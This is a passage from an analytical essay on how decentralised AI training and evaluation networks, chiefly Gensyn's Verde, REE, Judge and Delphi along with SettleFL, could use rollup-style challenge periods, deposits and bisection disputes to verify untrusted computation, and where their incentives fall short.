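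A newcomer needs more than the root of the large tree to take over another trainer's side of a dispute, though. Suppose trainer A posts the root of a correct run and disappears, and trainer B posts the root of a fake run that goes wrong at step 5,130. The referee compares the two trees from the top down and reaches that step in 13 rounds. To answer for A, a newcomer needs the hashes lower in A's tree, and without A's help it would have to rerun the job to get them.

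A could make the rescue much cheaper by publishing two things along with its result:

- **The hashes of all 8,000 steps.** They take up only 256 kilobytes. Anyone can check them against A's root and then answer the referee's questions as far as step 5,130 without running anything.
- **Its saved checkpoints.** The newcomer downloads the one from step 4,800, which takes about 13 minutes for 96 GB on a one-gigabit connection, and checks it against A's commitment. It then reruns 330 steps for about $413.

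Those 330 steps take about 21 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 21 days for the whole job. A has to wait until every trainer has committed to a result before publishing anything, because a lazy trainer could otherwise copy the hashes.

The newcomer also learns which side is right about step 5,130, because both sides accept the state before it. But it doesn't learn whether A's final model is correct, because nobody has checked the rest of A's run. Putting down a deposit on A's whole result would therefore be a serious risk, so the network should let the newcomer back only its answer for the disputed step. Rescues of this kind protect an honest trainer's work after a breakdown, but they don't help if no honest trainer took part.

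The newcomer also needs exactly the right software. REE (Reproducible Execution Environment) is Gensyn's toolchain for running finished models with identical results on different hardware. Gensyn warns in its documentation that results from earlier versions may not match when rerun with the current version, 0.8.0. Version 0.6.0 changed the exact output of one normalisation routine, and version 0.7.0 changed how some models' prompts are divided into tokens. If the same happened with training software, an outsider with a newer version could challenge an honest trainer in good faith and lose its deposit. The job specification should therefore name the exact version, and the network should keep that version available until the last possible dispute is over. Parts of REE are proprietary and come from Gensyn's servers, so outsiders who use it to check results depend on Gensyn.

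### The case for an approved list

Before BoLD, Arbitrum used an approved list of more than ten parties, all with well-known reputations. Such a list may be a better template for training than BoLD. Approved checkers could sign confidentiality agreements and see private datasets. A network could pay one of them to rerun a sample of each job, and it would know which companies the checkers rent their machines from. An attacker also couldn't flood a dispute with new accounts, the threat that BoLD's large deposits address.

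The drawback is that clients have to trust whoever maintains the list. That seems acceptable for a $10,000 job, where the alternative is to hope that a stranger will spend $10,000 on checking it. It would be less acceptable if the maintainer also competed for the work.

### Putting the referee on a blockchain

A BoLD dispute ends with a single instruction that a contract can check. Verde stops at a floating-point operator, so the parties would have to keep splitting the operator to reach a step that a contract could check. RepOps makes this further splitting practical for matrix multiplication because its fixed order of addition gives every partial sum one correct value.

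Suppose the disputed operator multiplies a vector by a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. The result has 4,096 entries, each of which is the sum of 4,096 products. The parties could continue as follows:

1. They find the first entry on which they differ.
2. Within that entry, they find the first partial sum on which they differ.
3. The contract checks one multiplication and one addition, using whole-number arithmetic that imitates floating-point rounding.

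Binary search takes 12 rounds to find the entry and 12 more to find the partial sum. Arbitrum's first protocol split the disputed range into *k* parts instead of two, which divides the number of rounds by log₂ *k*. Using 16 parts would reduce the 24 rounds to six. Each trainer would then send about 12 messages in the whole dispute instead of six, and each extra message would contain only about 512 bytes of hashes. Exponentials and other functions would need their own rules.

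This would remove the need for a jury but would still require a secure blockchain. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* (2026) describes Gensyn's own chain as a second-layer network built with the OP Stack, the software behind Optimism. If a training referee ran there, its verdicts would depend on that chain's security as well as on the rules for training disputes.

### Judge and Delphi

Gensyn first used Verde to evaluate models. Its *Introducing Judge* describes a system in which a model judges a question, several untrusted providers run the same evaluation, and Verde settles any disagreement. The client may serve as referee. In a demonstration, AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while Gensyn revealed evidence step by step. Early correct bets paid more than late ones, and Judge decided the answer.

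Prediction markets resemble rollups much more than fine-tuning jobs do, because traders have money at stake and rerunning a model to get one answer takes very little compute. Delphi, Gensyn's prediction-market platform, opened on its main network on 22 April 2026. In each market, an AI model decides which outcome occurred.

Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) described a plan, similar to the rollup template, for markets where people bet on which model would win a competition. The organisers would commit to the evaluation program and the dataset on the blockchain before trading opened. Anyone could then rerun the evaluation, and Verde's dispute process could "economically punish" an evaluator that returned a false result. The plan was still unfinished in December 2025, and Gensyn planned to publish its evaluations openly in the meantime.

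The settlement process that Gensyn described in 2026 is simpler. The market's creator runs the model. According to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, the creator can choose a commercial cloud model, whose answer others may be unable to reproduce, or an open model that runs in REE and produces a receipt. Gensyn's *Receipts* explains that a receipt links hashes of the model, prompt, settings and output. A quick check shows only that these hashes are consistent with one another. To confirm that the model gave that answer, somebody has to rerun the whole calculation. The process does not search for the first wrong step, which is little needed for a single answer. Verifying such a receipt for the illustrative training job would require a full rerun, at a cost of $10,000.

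Receipts also show why rollups put their inputs on the parent chain first. Open models in REE have no internet access, so the market's creator looks up the facts and adds them to the prompt. In Gensyn's example, the market is on whether oil will pass $120. If the price is $107 and the creator enters it, the model correctly answers no, but the receipt would still pass every check if the creator entered a different price.

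### A penalty for silence

The clearest financial penalty in Gensyn's accounts of Delphi is for missing a deadline. Gensyn's *Settling a Market*, written for the test network, gives creators 24 hours to settle. Creators who meet the deadline earn 1.5% of the trading volume. Those who miss it forfeit the money they put in to start the market, and everyone else gets a refund. The instructions describe no way to challenge the outcome after the creator picks it, and no penalty for picking the wrong one.

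Even the penalty for lateness may be too small. Gensyn's *Building Delphi*, published in May 2026 after the main network opened, says creators can start a market with any amount above zero. A creator could start one with $100 and bet $10,000 on the losing side from a second account. If the refund rule also applies on the main network and covers all trades, the creator could then let the deadline pass and get the $10,000 back, giving up the $100 and the creator's share of the fees.

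The same reasoning applies to a trainer that stops answering in a dispute. The penalty for not answering must be at least as large as the penalty for losing, because otherwise a trainer that knows it is losing would stop answering.

### Training at Gensyn

Gensyn's experiments in open training have stopped for now. The main one, RL Swarm, let anyone's computer join a shared reinforcement-learning system on the test network. By June 2026, Gensyn had marked RL Swarm and two smaller training products as paused. In late November, it listed all three in an archive in its documentation and stated that no official swarms were running. Its current developer tools are for running models, communication between AI agents and trading on Delphi.

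It's unclear how much training took place. AAP's December 2025 press release, *Gensyn Launches $AI Token Sale on Sonar*, reports more than 2 million trained models, while Binance's May 2026 page reports more than 230,000 trainings. The two figures may count different things, and neither shows how many results anyone checked.

After OPEN-1B, whose individual training steps anyone can rerun, Gensyn has begun training a larger auditable model called open-8b. Auditable models have two of a rollup's advantages, since the inputs are available and a spot check takes far less computation than the whole job. But training them doesn't test the one-honest-trainer assumption, because no client is hiring strangers and choosing between their results.

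The table separates what Gensyn has put into use from what it has only announced or proposed:

| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Verde disputes between evaluators in Judge | Deployed, according to Gensyn, but Judge is not among the tools on its documentation's front page |
| Receipts that anyone can verify by rerunning a model | Live, and optional for Delphi markets |
| Outside companies that run REE for market creators | Live for partner markets |
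| Loss of starting money for late settlement | In the test network's rules of April 2026 |
| Verde disputes with penalties in Delphi | Planned in December 2025 |
| Staking of Gensyn's token for network security | Announced in December 2025 |
| Random partial reruns of training, with penalties | Proposed as an extension to Verde |

Gensyn's accounts of Judge, Delphi and receipts mention no case of a provider losing a deposit for a false computation. Gensyn's emphasis has also shifted. Binance's page describes it as a network that opens up computing and training to anyone, while Gensyn's home page in November 2026, *machines that predict the future*, describes a research and production lab.

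### Rollup rules for paying participants

A training network can also use a challenge period for its payments. *SettleFL* (Liang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) does this for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own private data. A coordinator called the aggregator combines their updates after each round and decides how much each participant has earned.

In the cheaper of the system's two versions, the aggregator posts only a hash of the list of rewards. Participants check the list on their own computers and send something to the blockchain only if they find a mistake. A single cryptographic proof then settles the dispute, without a search over several rounds. Liang and colleagues tested the system on an Ethereum test network and with up to 800 participants, and put the cost of settling 50 rounds of rewards at about $4. A participant who catches the aggregator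 cheating leaves and loses at most one round's reward.

The rollup template fits well here because the list is short and easy to check, and the people checking it are the ones owed the money. In the other version, the aggregator attaches a proof to every list, so nobody has to wait. Liang and colleagues recommend this only when the burden of waiting outweighs the extra blockchain fees and the time needed to produce the proof. For a whole training run, the same comparison strongly favours waiting, because a week's delay costs the illustrative trainers $69 in interest, while proving the run would cost about $1.4 million.

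SettleFL, however, takes the participants' scores as given. It guarantees that each participant gets the reward its score earns, even if that participant faked its training and fooled whoever assigned the score. Other designs, such as OVIG and MAGNET, address whether participants train honestly, but they again depend on an honest majority.
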